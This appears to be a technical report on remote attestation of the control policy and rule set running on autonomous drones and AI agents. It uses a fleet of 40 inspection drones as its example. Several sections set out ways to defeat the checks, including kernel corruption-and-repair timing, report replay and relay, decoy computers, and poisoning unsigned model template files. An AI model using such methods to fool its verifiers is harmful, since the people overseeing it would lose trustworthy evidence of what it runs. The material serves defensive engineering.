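# Cryptographic attestation of the policy version running on distributed autonomous platforms

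## What policy attestation proves

In remote attestation, a computer sends a signed report of the software it has loaded, and a distant party checks the report before relying on the computer. The computer's hardware protects the signing key, so tampered software cannot simply forge a clean report. Engineers developed the procedure for PCs and servers. On an autonomous platform such as a drone, a vehicle or a software agent, it is used more narrowly, to show the people responsible for the platform that its decision-making software is the version they authorised.

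As a running example, suppose two operators own 40 inspection drones between them. An authorising body (whoever has the right to approve or withdraw a version) has approved version 7 of the drones' policy and withdrawn version 6 because of a flaw. Each drone carries 2 GiB of model weights, the learned numbers of the neural network that turns camera images and sensor readings into steering. A mission lasts 45 minutes, and a drone can lose contact with base for up to 20 minutes. These figures are illustrative. Before any drone takes off, both operators want to know that it carries version 7.

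### Two things called policy

"Policy" can mean two things on an autonomous platform, so this report uses separate terms. The control policy, which is a policy in the machine learning sense, is the software that turns sensing into action, usually a trained model with its settings. The rule set, which is a policy in the security and administrative sense, is the list of explicit limits on the control policy, such as permitted areas and heights for a drone or permitted tools and actions for a software agent.

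A check has to identify both the weights and the settings, such as no-fly zones, because an attacker can change the platform's behavior by altering either. Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies*, point out that drone systems often keep no-fly zones in a database, and that an injection attack (input that the database executes as a command) can turn those zones off. This attack leaves the weights unchanged, so a check of the weights alone would pass. Conversely, a drone with the right no-fly zones still has the flaw if it runs the version 6 weights.

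Software agents have the same split. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates the model, which can be identified by a hash of its weights, from the configured agent, which can be identified by a hash of its system prompt (its standing instructions). Two deployments of the same weights have the same model identity even if they behave differently. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft led by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, also lists the weights and the guardrail files (system prompts, filter rules, safety policies) as separate items to check. It advises developers to keep guardrails in their own files, because a change to a rule written into the application code shows up only as a change somewhere in the whole application.

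"Version 7" therefore means one fixed combination of control policy, rule set and settings. Change any part and it is a different policy version.

### Hashes, signatures and roots of trust

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes whether the input is a sentence or 2 GiB of weights. Changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated output, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one. A measurement is a hash of code or data, recorded before the machine uses that code or data. A reference value is the measurement that an authorised version should produce. A hash identifies a file but does not describe what the file does.

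A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer uses a secret private key to sign a piece of data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed exactly that data. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party, such as the security chip in one drone. Checking a certificate requires the issuer's public key, which may come in another certificate. The chain ends at a key that the checker already holds and has decided to accept.

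A similar regress occurs inside the machine. A corrupted program can give a false hash of itself, so something else has to measure it first, and something else again has to measure that. The regress stops at the root of trust, a component, usually hardware, that everyone has to assume works correctly. According to *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), roots of trust are mostly the components for which the device produces no evidence, so someone, typically the manufacturer, has to vouch for them. The root of trust holds the attestation key, the private key that signs the measurements.

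### Secure boot, measured boot and remote attestation

A computer starts in stages. A small program in read-only memory starts a bootloader, which starts the operating system's kernel, which starts the applications. *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* explains that with secure boot, or verified boot, the system verifies the next component at each stage before running it. The settings determine which software is allowed to run. The NSA notes that the defaults on most devices block unsigned and unknown boot software but allow many mainstream operating systems.

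In measured boot, each stage records the hash of the next in a protected place and then runs it whatever the hash is. *Boot Guard*, part of the documentation for the open-source boot program Slim Bootloader, lists this as one of measured boot's main distinguishing features: it does not halt on an error, because the checking happens after the whole system has started. In early trusted computing, this was called authenticated boot. *Secure Boot and Authenticated Boot Processes* explains that the platform may end up in any state, but the record will show which state that is.

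If someone loads version 6 onto a drone after its withdrawal, secure boot will probably let it run, because the authorising body's signature on it is still mathematically valid. To block it, the drone also needs a record of which versions are out of date. Secure boot sends the base no report in either case. Measured boot also lets version 6 run, but records its hash. Remote attestation then sends that record to someone with a current list of authorised versions. It can't stop the drone by itself, so a system or a person at the other end has to refuse take-off.

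What attestation proves also depends on how far up the boot chain the measuring goes. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, the read-only program measures the bootloader, which measures the kernel and must be unable to alter the record about itself. They add that the kernel could then measure an application. The drones need this optional step. If measuring stops at the kernel, the operators learn that the right operating system started, but not whether it loaded version 6 or version 7.

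*What measured boot and trusted boot means for Linux* objects that the names "secure boot" and "trusted boot" both suggest an absolute property of the system, whereas the user of someone else's machine relies on its owner to measure correctly and to have built something worth trusting. Each of the two operators relies on the other in the same way when dealing with the other's drones.

### One report, from drone to launch decision

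The usual vocabulary for attestation comes from RFC 9334, an architecture by Birkholz and colleagues that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most internet protocols, published as an informational document. It defines roles but does not specify a message format. One organisation or machine may hold several roles.

| Role | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence: signed measurements of itself | The drone |
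| Verifier | Checks the evidence and signs an attestation result | A server at base |
| Relying party | Acts on the attestation result | The system that clears take-off |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware and keys | The maker of the drone's security chip |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The authorising body |
| Verifier owner | Sets the verifier's criteria | The operator's security staff |
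| Relying party owner | Sets the rules for acting on a result | The operator's flight manager |

RFC 9334 calls the verifier's criteria an "appraisal policy". Since "policy" already has two meanings here, "appraisal rules" is the safer name.

When a drone powers up, its boot chain measures each stage, and the last stage hashes the weights and the rule set before loading them. The server sends a nonce, an unpredictable random number. The root of trust signs the stored measurements together with the nonce, and the drone sends the signed bundle back as evidence. The server follows the certificates from the drone's attestation key up to the chip maker's key, checks the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it just sent, and compares the measurements with the reference values for version 7 of the policy. *Remote Attestation*, a literature review by Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), divides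 the exchange into four steps (generate a challenge, send it, compute a proof, validate the proof) and notes that the verifier needs to know beforehand which states are valid. Without reference values, the server could verify the signature on a hash but couldn't tell whether the hash came from an approved policy.

If everything matches, the server signs an attestation result and passes it to the launch system. The launch system checks the server's signature, applies its own rules, such as a maximum age for the result, and clears the drone if the result passes. It refuses clearance by default, because under RFC 9334 a relying party does not assume an attester is compliant until it receives an authentic, satisfactory result. If the measurements are those of version 6, the evidence is still genuine, but the server rejects the drone because its appraisal rules exclude that version. The rejection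 therefore depends on the server's list being correct.

The drone signs the evidence with its key, and the server signs the result with its own. The launch system therefore needs to accept only the server's key, not the keys of 40 drones and their chip makers. RFC 9334 describes two ways to route these messages. In the passport model, the drone collects its result from the server and presents it to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence from the drone and forwards it to the server.

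### Signing proves, encryption hides

Attestation relies on signing, so the phrase "encrypted attestation" emphasizes the wrong operation. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a report, but by itself it does not show who wrote it. Anyone with the server's public key can encrypt a false report that the server will decrypt without error. A signed report proves the same thing whether or not it is encrypted.

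Under RFC 9334, messages with sensitive content are expected to have integrity protection, while encryption is optional. The RFC allows unsigned evidence over a channel that authenticates the sender, in which case the proof comes from that authentication, but it warns that sending evidence unsigned always creates significant risk.

There are still good reasons to encrypt. An eavesdropper can learn from an unencrypted report which software a device runs, so anyone in radio range could discover that a drone is still on version 6 and has its flaw. The policy itself may also need to be kept secret. In one of the RFC's use cases, a manufacturer wants to keep customers from reading the machine-learning model in its devices. The manufacturer's server releases the model, or the key that decrypts it, only after a protected part of the device passes attestation.

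Authenticated encryption and shared secret keys are slightly less clear-cut cases. Authenticated encryption attaches a check value to the encrypted data, so that an altered file fails to decrypt. The check value provides integrity separately from the concealment. Spina and colleagues propose this method for model weights, arguing that weight files can exceed 100 GB and that hashing them all at start-up would take too long. Banks and colleagues list a shared secret key among the common assumptions of attestation protocols for small devices. A message authenticated with that key convinces the verifier, but it proves nothing to a third party because the verifier could have produced it. This is a real weakness for two operators who may one day dispute what a drone was running, and signatures avoid it.

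### What a valid report supports

A valid report about version 7 supports the claim that hardware holding a particular attestation key, which the chip maker certified, signed these measurements after the server issued its nonce, and that the measurements equal the reference values for version 7. Each part of this claim, about the hardware, the measurements and the timing, is a little weaker than it sounds.

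The hardware part depends on a key, and if someone extracts it, another machine can produce the same evidence. A manufacturer's certificate may also show only that the signer is a genuine device of that make. RFC 9334 gives the example of a company that wants only its own healthy laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The operators likewise need a list of the keys in their own 40 drones.

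The measurements cover only what the boot chain hashed, and they are reliable only if the software being measured cannot interfere with the code that measures it. Banks and colleagues describe an infected device that keeps a clean copy of the correct code and answers challenges from that copy while running something different. They name nonces as the usual countermeasure, but a nonce only prevents the reuse of an old answer. A device that can choose what it hashes can still compute a fresh answer from the clean copy. Isolating the measuring code prevents this.

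The nonce establishes when the drone signed the report, but not when the measurements in it were taken. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values in a report may be much older than its signature, for example if a device saved them at boot until it had a network connection. The report therefore shows that the drone loaded version 7 when it started. The inference that it is still running version 7 holds if nothing has replaced the software since.

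A valid report does not show that the policy is safe. Every drone carrying version 6 would have passed attestation the day before the authorising body withdrew it, because the flaw was inside the authorised files. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, call this the most critical shortcoming of the technique, because it certifies which executable is running but leaves users to trust the vendor about how it behaves. The gap is wider with trained models, since even the developer cannot tell from the weights how a model will behave. Otsuka and colleagues add that a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's training data, intended use and test results, gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one described. Attestation can show that a drone is running the file that was tested, but not that the tests were adequate.

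The attestation report also does not show that the platform's inputs are true. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and Shrestha and colleagues explain that a drone will accept a false signal slightly stronger than the real one. A drone attested as running version 7 with an intact rule set can then fly into a forbidden area while its computed position stays inside the permitted one. Software agents have a similar weakness to prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in a web page or document as instructions. Spina and colleagues say that infrastructure attestation does not cover prompt injection.

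The report also does not show that version 7 will still be running later. RFC 9334 states that the attester's state might change immediately after it generates its evidence. Limiting the age of the evidence shortens the period in which a change could go undetected, but does not eliminate it. Spina and colleagues start their framework from this problem, because a system that passes its checks at boot may later load unauthorised code that those checks cannot detect. In the example, a report from the launch pad is 45 minutes old when the drone lands, and for up to 20 minutes of the flight the base cannot request another.

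### From trusted computing to AI systems

Around 2000 an industry group, the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, and then its successor, the Trusted Computing Group, specified a chip for PCs that stores measurements and signs them. Media and software companies saw a way to enforce copying restrictions on customers' machines. Critics objected that the hardware guarded the computer against its owner as well as against others, and the free-software activist Richard Stallman called it "treacherous computing". The objection describes the mechanism fairly, but the same property is desirable in a shared fleet, where an operator should not be able to make its own drones send the other operator a false report.

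In 2004 Haldar and colleagues tried to attest behaviour directly. Their trusted virtual machine, a layer that runs portable code such as Java bytecode, checks or enforces properties that a remote party requests, then attests the result. For example, the party might require that a program use a restricted interface with no arbitrary network connections. They prototyped it with a peer-to-peer protocol and a distributed computing program. Their method still relied on the older one, because the virtual machine itself had to be attested by signed hash.

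Their method relies on the classes, types and method signatures in bytecode, and they considered native machine code too low-level for it. Two gigabytes of neural-network weights have even less structure to analyse, so the method seems unlikely to work for a control policy. It is more likely to work for the rule set. People can analyse a small program that blocks any command to leave the permitted area, and its limit applies whatever the weights compute, at least while the drone's position estimate is correct.

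Work on AI systems has mostly gone back to identifying files, with more care about which ones. The machine-learning use case in RFC 9334, from 2023, is about keeping a model secret. The framework by Spina and colleagues is about integrity, and combines the separate checks on weights and guardrails with repeated checks while the system runs. MITRE (2026) released the framework, which is still a draft, for public review on 16 July, together with the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary and the University of Kansas. It is meant for cloud, edge, tactical and on-premise computing, and allows for intermittent connections. The protocols it lists for sending out results include MQTT, which is already common where links are slow and unreliable. The framework gathers run-time evidence every 60 seconds by default. A drone out of contact for 20 minutes could keep gathering evidence, but the base would learn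 the outcome only once the link came back.

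## Deciding which attackers the attestation must withstand

A threat model is a written list of the attackers a system must withstand, what each can reach, and the attacks the system is not expected to stop. It should come before the choice of chip or protocol, because a design that defeats one attacker may be useless against another. For example, someone with laboratory equipment may be able to extract the key from a security chip that protects it against malware.

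Designers who write the threat model after the design are tempted to exclude the attacks their tools could not stop. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) acknowledge doing some of this in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*. They call their adversary model a by-product of the design work, and say they ruled out certain attacks because standard Linux tools left them with two weaknesses. Stating such a limit is enough in a research paper, but the owners of 40 drones need to know about it before they buy.

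For the drones, the threat model can start from the launch system's decision to clear a drone for take-off or refuse, which depends on the attestation evidence. The operators then list everything that could cause a wrong clearance if someone corrupted it, including the weights, the rule set, the boot chain, the attestation key, the reference values, the server at base and the radio link. For each attacker, they note which of these the attacker controls and try to write a true sentence such as "Even if an intruder has administrator rights on a drone, the launch system will not clear it with altered weights." If they can't, someone has to deal with that attacker by other means, and the threat model should state who.

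### Intruders, insiders and honest mistakes

A remote intruder breaks into a drone's computer over a network or through a maintenance laptop. With administrator rights, the intruder can replace the weights or edit the no-fly zones, but can't touch the hardware. Attestation must guarantee that the change appears in the measurements. It can do this if the intruder cannot reach the measuring code or the attestation key. Otherwise, a valid signature may cover false measurements. *AMORT-V1* (2026), a protocol for industrial controllers, allows for a compromised device that submits arbitrary measurements under its own identity. The protocol authenticates a report's origin and time, but does not guarantee that the reported state is correct.

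In *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols*, Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 40 protocols for checking many devices together. They distinguish malware that can only alter a device's memory from malware that can also restore it, for example by erasing itself before an expected check. A protocol designed to detect the first kind can miss the second, because the device's memory may look normal when it is checked.

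The threat model should also cover the server at base. Shrestha and colleagues describe a virus that spread on removable drives at Creech Air Force Base in 2011, crossed the barrier between classified and public networks, and recorded pilots' keystrokes during Predator and Reaper missions. An intruder who got that far into the operators' systems could make the server sign a favourable result for any drone. Spina and colleagues recommend recording a hash of the verifier's appraisal rules as evidence, because a tampered verifier could sign false passes with full authority.

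A supplier or insider can insert a different policy before release. If a contractor swaps the weights after the authorising body has hashed version 7, the measurements will not match and the server will reject the drones. But if the swap happens before hashing, the authorising body hashes and signs the wrong file, and every drone carrying it passes attestation.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) is designed to withstand a dishonest developer who supplies forged or outdated reference values, or mixes values from different releases. It builds and audits the software inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and can attest to them. *Kettle* (2026) also attests the build, to prove which source code revision and packages went into it. These methods suit the drones' ordinary software better than their model weights, which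 come from a training run, because a record of the training files would not show whether someone had poisoned those files.

An insider may also hold valid credentials for installing software. Spina and colleagues address this with two tiers of reference values. The platform vendor sets the values for the kernel, operating system and monitoring software, and the customer's own list cannot override them. This would prevent an operator's employee from approving a modified kernel, but a dishonest person at the authorising body could still approve a bad policy.

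Honest mistakes are the easiest case. A technician might update 37 drones and miss three, or restore an old backup. Because nobody is hiding the old version, the server catches it by checking against its list of authorised versions. The same check catches deliberate rollback, in which an attacker returns a drone to an older, correctly signed version. The check is likely to fail only when the list is outdated. If one operator's server still accepts the old version, it will clear the three missed drones.

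### Attackers on the network

The usual assumption is that a network attacker has total control of the link and can read, alter, delay, drop and insert messages. Ahmadi and colleagues list three ways to use this control against attestation. An attacker can hold back a request until an attack elsewhere has finished, drop every report that shows a problem, or record a healthy report and resend it later.

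The verifier must reject old reports and reports from another machine, and must never treat a missing report as a pass. Including a nonce in each challenge lets the verifier detect old reports, but it does not stop a relay attack, in which the attacker forwards the challenge to a different, healthy drone and returns that drone's genuine answer. To stop a relay, the verifier must also tie the evidence to the machine it is checking.

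No protocol can deliver a blocked message, so the operators have to decide how to treat a missing report. The framework by Spina and colleagues treats it as a failure, using a "dead man's switch" that withdraws trust if no report arrives within a set time. They recommend setting this to twice the reporting interval, which is two minutes at their default interval of 60 seconds. The drones can lose contact for 20 minutes on an ordinary mission, so the default would routinely fail healthy aircraft. The launch system's rule of refusing take-off by default is more practical, although it lets anyone who can jam the launch pad ground the fleet.

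### The dishonest operator and the captor

Attestation is hardest when the party under suspicion controls the hardware. Suppose one operator prefers version 6 because it finishes inspections faster, but wants a second operator to believe that its drones run version 7. The first operator has administrator rights, a workshop and as much time as it likes. Attestation must produce evidence that convinces the second operator even though the first controls the drones.

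The defences against a remote intruder also work against a dishonest operator who uses only software, but they may not stop one with physical access. *TEE Anchor* (2026) assumes that an attacker who can physically reach a machine with Intel's SGX or TDX protection can extract the attestation key and forge reports, because those systems hold the key in main memory. By contrast, *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) assumes that the hardware's owner can't forge attestation signatures, even with full physical control of the host. If *TEE Anchor* is right about TDX, that assumption fails against an owner willing to attack the memory. A drone with a separate security chip would not have this exact weakness, but its operators would still need to consider how much a physical attack on that chip would cost.

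The operator may not need the key. It could leave the approved computer in the drone, running version 7 and answering every challenge, and connect the motors to a second computer running version 6. The evidence would be genuine, but it would describe a computer that isn't flying the drone. Motor controllers that accept commands only from the attested computer would make this more difficult, though the operator could replace those too. Attestation therefore makes cheating harder for an operator who opens the casing but cannot rule it out, so the other operator still needs inspections and perhaps tamper-evident seals.

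It also matters who runs the verifier. *AMORT-V1* includes an attacker who controls the machine that collects the reports, and who suppresses records or shows different histories to different verifiers. If the first operator's server certifies that operator's drones, the second operator is relying on the first's word.

A captor also holds the hardware, but usually lacks a valid login and holds only the drones it has taken. Shrestha and colleagues cite the capture of an American RQ-170 drone, which they say an attacker forced down by jamming and falsifying GPS signals. Attestation must guarantee that a captured drone cannot return as a trusted member of the fleet, and that its capture does not expose the other 39.

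Giving each drone its own key makes it feasible to protect the other 39. In SIMPLE+, a protocol described by Ahmadi and colleagues, all devices share two secret keys with the verifier, so an attacker who captures one device can impersonate the entire group. Keeping out the captured drone is harder, since the captor may have its key. Several protocols detect capture by checking for absent devices, assuming that a physical attack takes a device offline for a noticeable time. Here, if the captor needs less than 20 minutes, the operators could not distinguish the attack from an ordinary loss of contact. If the attack takes longer, they can notice the absence and revoke the drone's key.

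Many published designs leave out both attackers. *PAL*M* (2026), which attests large generative models, gives its adversary control of the host machine but excludes physical attacks. So does *PDRIMA* (2025), a design for a type of Arm processor common in embedded devices. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) assumes an attacker can modify files on a vehicle but cannot physically attack the component that supplies the evidence. *Kettle* covers software attacks by an operator's own staff but excludes attacks in which they probe the memory hardware. That exclusion is reasonable in a guarded data centre, where few employees can touch the machines, but less so for a drone operator, whose mechanics handle the hardware every day.

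### Attestation as a game

Thomas and colleagues describe attestation as a game between an adversary and the attestation system. The adversary can corrupt or replace components, and can repair them to pass a check. The attestation system selects what to measure and in what order, within the rules of its protocol. The adversary wins a run if the verifier accepts the system while it is corrupted, and otherwise the attestation system wins.

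Under these rules, a verifier always wins if it rejects every drone or if its machines cannot be corrupted. No attestation is trustworthy against an all-powerful adversary. A useful result must therefore specify which adversaries a particular design can withstand.

The order of measurement can determine whether attestation detects an attack. Suppose an adversary has corrupted a drone's kernel, the core of its operating system, and loaded version 6 of the policy. If the drone hashes its policy weights before checking the kernel, the corrupted kernel can give the hashing program a clean copy of version 7. The adversary then repairs the kernel before it is checked. Both measurements look correct, so the attestation passes even though the drone has version 6 loaded.

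If the order is reversed, so that the kernel check runs before the hash, the check finds a kernel that is still corrupted. If the adversary has already repaired the kernel, the hashing program reads the real weights and reports version 6. To avoid detection, the adversary must corrupt the kernel again between the check and the hash. Thomas and colleagues assume that a repair can be quick but that a new corruption takes skill, and therefore time. In their prototype, a full attestation took 5.48 seconds on average, of which the kernel check took 5.05, leaving less than half a second for everything else.

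Their prototype is a gateway that filters email between a restricted network and a more open one. Their adversary may log in as administrator, change many of the files, start the machine in any state, send it any input, and corrupt and repair its kernel. It has four main limits:

- It cannot modify the hardware or the firmware that starts the boot, including through the supply chain.
- It cannot break the kernel's access rules without first corrupting the kernel.
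- It is not a "fast attestation-triggered" adversary, meaning one that can corrupt a component quickly at a moment chosen to fit the attestation schedule.
- It is not "attestation-attuned", meaning able to exploit the two weaknesses that the Linux tools left in the design. One is that the kernel checker gets its information from the kernel it is checking. The other is that a corrupted kernel can reveal a secret that controls use of the signing key.

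Software searched for every way to insert corruptions and repairs into the sequence of measurements. It found winning attacks for an adversary free to corrupt any component at any time. With all four limits in place, it found none, but loosening any one of them gave the adversary a way to win again.

They also staged real attacks, and the prototype detected a malicious kernel module and altered application files that the attacker had not restored. But they confirmed that a corrupted kernel can switch off the system's file checks, after which an attacker could replace the kernel checker with a dummy that always reports success. They did not try to replay or forge evidence, and the prototype emulated the security chip in software. The experiments therefore support the software part of the argument more than the hardware part.

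Thomas and colleagues say better isolation could remove the last limit. The limit on timing has to stay, because measuring in the right order would be pointless against an adversary who can strike quickly on cue. This is a problem for the drones because Thomas and colleagues define a "short" time as lasting from the start of an attestation to the end of the operation it justifies. If that operation is a 45-minute flight, the limit excludes anyone who can corrupt a drone within about 45 minutes of a launch check whose timing is easy to predict. Assuming there are no such adversaries is much less plausible than assuming that none can strike within a few seconds.

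### MITRE's model for cloud computing

In their MITRE-led framework, Spina and colleagues consider more kinds of attacker than the attestation game does, but analyse them less formally. Three contributors worked on both, so the two are not independent. The framework covers four adversaries: the operator of the host machine, another customer on the same hardware, an insider with valid deployment credentials, and an outsider on the network. The operator may control the host's operating system, storage and network. The other customer matters less on a drone, unless someone else's software shares the drone's processor.

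Its threat matrix pairs 17 threats with countermeasures. For example, a minimum version number blocks a return to vulnerable firmware, and a kernel monitor looks for kernel malware. Some entries also list a remaining gap. Behavioural monitoring may detect what an attacker does after exploiting an application, but it does not prevent the exploit. The matrix has no entry for malware that repairs the kernel before the next check, which is the central move in the attestation game.

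Spina and colleagues list five remaining risks: denial of service, undiscovered side channels (leaks through effects such as timing), flaws in the application itself, attacks that change only data, and physical attacks. In their example of a data attack, an attacker changes a flag in memory that marks a user as an administrator, and neither the kernel nor the behavioural monitor raises an alarm. An attacker could similarly change a drone's rule set by altering the coordinates of a no-fly zone in memory after the drone has hashed and loaded the file.

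The framework leaves physical attacks out of its threat model and relies on the cloud provider's security controls to prevent them. In a data centre, guards and locked rooms can restrain a dishonest administrator. The inspection drones have no third party to protect them, because the operator who would guard the hardware is also a potential attacker. Anyone who adapts the framework for drones therefore has to include physical attacks in the threat model.

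### Threats that attestation cannot address

Some threats, such as the flaw in version 6, leave every measurement correct. Only better testing and review before approval can catch flaws like that one.

False sensor data also leaves the software unchanged. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* assumes that a vehicle's physical state is reported faithfully. The drone operators can't assume this about GPS, so they need to check it against other sensors.

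An attacker may also craft inputs that mislead the model even when the sensors work correctly. Shrestha and colleagues warn that subtle changes to what a drone senses can make it avoid obstacles that don't exist. Attestation would correctly identify version 7 as the policy that made the mistake, but the defence has to come from training, testing and limits on what the control policy may do.

Jamming blocks the drone's communications or its GPS reception, and attestation can't restore either. If a drone must land whenever it can't send a report, an attacker who wants to capture it can bring it down by jamming the link. The operators should therefore set the rule for missed reports in flight separately from the rule at take-off.

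### The threat model for the 40 drones

The two operators could fill in their threat model as follows. The last column lists what they have to arrange besides attestation.

| Case | What the attacker controls | What attestation must guarantee | Can it? | What else the operators need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Software on a drone, but not its hardware | No take-off with altered weights or rule set | Yes, if the measuring code and key are protected; a launch check misses later changes | Checks during the mission; protection for the server at base |
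| Supplier or insider | Files or reference values before release | Drones run exactly what the authorising body hashed | Yes for a swap after hashing; no for one before | Independent review and testing before approval |
| Dishonest operator | Its own drones, workshop and server | Evidence that the other operator can trust | Largely against software tricks; only partly against physical ones | Inspections, seals and a verifier that the other operator trusts |
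| Captor | One or more drones, with time to dismantle them | Captured drones cannot rejoin; the rest stay safe | Yes for the rest, with separate keys; only partly for the captured drones | Prompt reporting of losses and revocation of keys |
| Network attacker | All messages between drones and base | Old, borrowed or missing reports never earn clearance | Yes, if evidence is fresh and tied to the right drone; it cannot force delivery | A backup link and a separate rule for silence in flight |
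| Honest mistake | Nothing; a drone still has version 6 | The server notices and refuses take-off | Yes, if its list is current | One shared list of authorised versions |
| Outside attestation | The approval process, the drone's surroundings or the radio spectrum | Nothing it can guarantee | No | Policy testing, sensor cross-checks and a plan for jamming |

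## Defining and authorising a policy version

The server at base can recognise version 7 only if the authorising body has decided exactly which files make up that version. The authorising body records its decision in a manifest, which is a signed list of the files, their hashes and the conditions for using them. The manifest's own hash identifies the policy version. If anyone alters a listed file, its hash no longer matches the manifest, and rewriting the manifest to match would change the manifest's hash. These checks do not detect changes to unlisted files.

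### What belongs in the manifest

A file belongs in the manifest if changing it could change what the platform does. For the inspection drones, the manifest must include at least the following files:

| Item | Example on a drone | What could change under the same hash if the manifest omitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The 2 GiB file that the drone loads | The whole control policy |
| Model configuration | Layer sizes, scaling of the steering output | The drone turns twice as sharply with the same weights |
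| Input processing | Camera calibration, image resizing | Every obstacle appears to one side of its true position |
| Inference software | The program and libraries that run the network | The program ignores the network's output |
| Rule set | No-fly zones, height and speed limits | A no-fly zone disappears |
| Guardrail files | Filters that reject implausible steering commands; for a software agent, its system prompt and content filters | The filter lets everything through |
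| Mission parameters | Route, return height, action on losing contact | The drone keeps flying when it should return |

Publishers of AI models often sign only part of such a list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes how publishers commonly sign the weights or the packaged program but leave templates and metadata files open to later edits. (A template is the text that a program wraps around a user's input to a language model.) The paper's attack uses those unsigned files. Signing the entire bundle and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack.

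Even the entry for weights can name the wrong file. Developers often quantise a trained network, storing each weight in fewer bits so that the network fits on a smaller computer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that model signing usually covers the full-precision weights, whereas many users run a quantised file made from them, often by a different party. The signature does not identify that quantised file. If the drones' 2 GiB file is a quantised version of a larger network, the manifest needs the hash of the 2 GiB file.

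The list must also include every executable file the drone loads, because a drone could hold every listed file unaltered and still load an extra library that overrides the steering. Spina and colleagues therefore require checking that no undeclared executable files load, as well as checking the declared ones.

### Harmless edits and mission settings

An overlong manifest creates unnecessary policy versions. If it includes the documentation, for example, correcting a spelling mistake creates a new version, which needs tests, approval and delivery to 40 drones. Reviewers who approve dozens of trivial versions will probably stop reading them closely.

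Signing tools let the publisher exclude files for this reason. The documentation for *model_signing.hashing*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, gives a README as its example of a file to ignore. By default, the tool skips only Git's version-control files. The signer and the checker must use the same exclusions. If the checker excludes more files than the signer did, an attacker may be able to edit a file that the signer meant to protect.

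Trivial differences in format can also change a hash. Two manifests with the same entries in different orders have different hashes, so the authorising body should specify the order and format of the entries.

It is harder to decide whether mission parameters belong in the manifest, because they affect behaviour but change with every flight. If the manifest listed each route, every flight would be a new version, but if it left routes out, anyone with access to the mission file could send a drone somewhere else. A workable compromise is to put limits in the manifest, such as a maximum height of 120 metres and the site boundary, and have the operator sign a separate mission file for each flight. The drone measures both files. The server then checks that the manifest is the one for version 7 and that the mission file stays within its limits, so it would reject a return height of 200 metres.

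Spina and colleagues use a similar arrangement for AI systems that look up outside documents while they run. The platform's vendor restricts the data sources, and a customer may authorise further sources only within those restrictions.

### Measuring 2 GiB of weights

The simplest measurement is one SHA-256 hash over the whole file. The time it takes depends heavily on the hardware. In *Standards-based Remote Attestation for Internet-of-Things Swarms*, Song, Vučinić and Watteyne found that the nRF52840 microcontroller on a robot a few centimetres across took about 780 milliseconds to hash 520 kB. At that speed, 2 GiB would take about 54 minutes, which is longer than the drones' mission. A chip that small could not run the drones' network anyway, but its slowness is a good reason not to give the hashing to a small chip beside the main computer.

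A server can hash files far faster. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured how long it took to hash model-sized files after downloading them. Hashing added about 13 seconds for 14 GB (roughly 1 GB per second), when the file still fitted in memory, and nearly 20 minutes for 140 GB (roughly 118 MB per second), when the server had to read the file from disk again. At these speeds, 2 GiB would take about 2 seconds from memory or 18 seconds from disk. A drone's processor is likely to be slower than the server's, though its storage may be faster than the rented disk in this test.

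Kliukovkin also hashed the files while they were downloading, which added less than 0.1% to the time for the two larger sizes because the processor could hash data faster than it arrived. A drone could hash its weights in the same way as it reads them from storage into memory. This is also safer than hashing the stored file and then reading it again, since an attacker could swap the file between the two reads.

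#### Checking one block at a time

A Merkle tree is a way of hashing a file in pieces. For the drones, the authorising body cuts the 2 GiB file into 512 blocks of 4 MiB and hashes each one. These hashes are the leaves of the tree. The authorising body then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, leaving 256 hashes, then 128, and so on. After nine rounds one hash remains, called the root, and the manifest needs to list only the root.

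To check a single block, the drone hashes it and combines the result with the neighbouring hash at each of the nine levels. If the final hash matches the root in the manifest, the block is correct. With SHA-256, the nine neighbouring hashes take up 9 × 32 = 288 bytes, so the drone reads 4 MiB and 288 bytes instead of 2 GiB. It can keep the neighbouring hashes in ordinary storage, because a false one would produce the wrong root.

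Building the tree still requires reading the whole file once, but many blocks can be hashed at the same time, and parts of the file can be rechecked later without rereading the rest. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) built Merkle trees on a graphics processor (GPU), where a network's weights are often already loaded. This was up to 269 times faster than hashing on the main processor (CPU). With SHA-256, it was at most 30 times faster, because modern CPUs have special instructions for that function.

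It is tempting to check a few random blocks and skip the rest. Liu and Tsai give the standard formula for the chance of catching an alteration this way. If an attacker has altered *m* of *N* blocks and the checker examines *k* at random, the chance of detection is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

With 51 of the 512 blocks altered, checking 28 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block. With a single altered block, the formula reduces to *k*/*N*, so 28 checks give about a 5% chance of finding it, and reaching 95% requires 487 checks.

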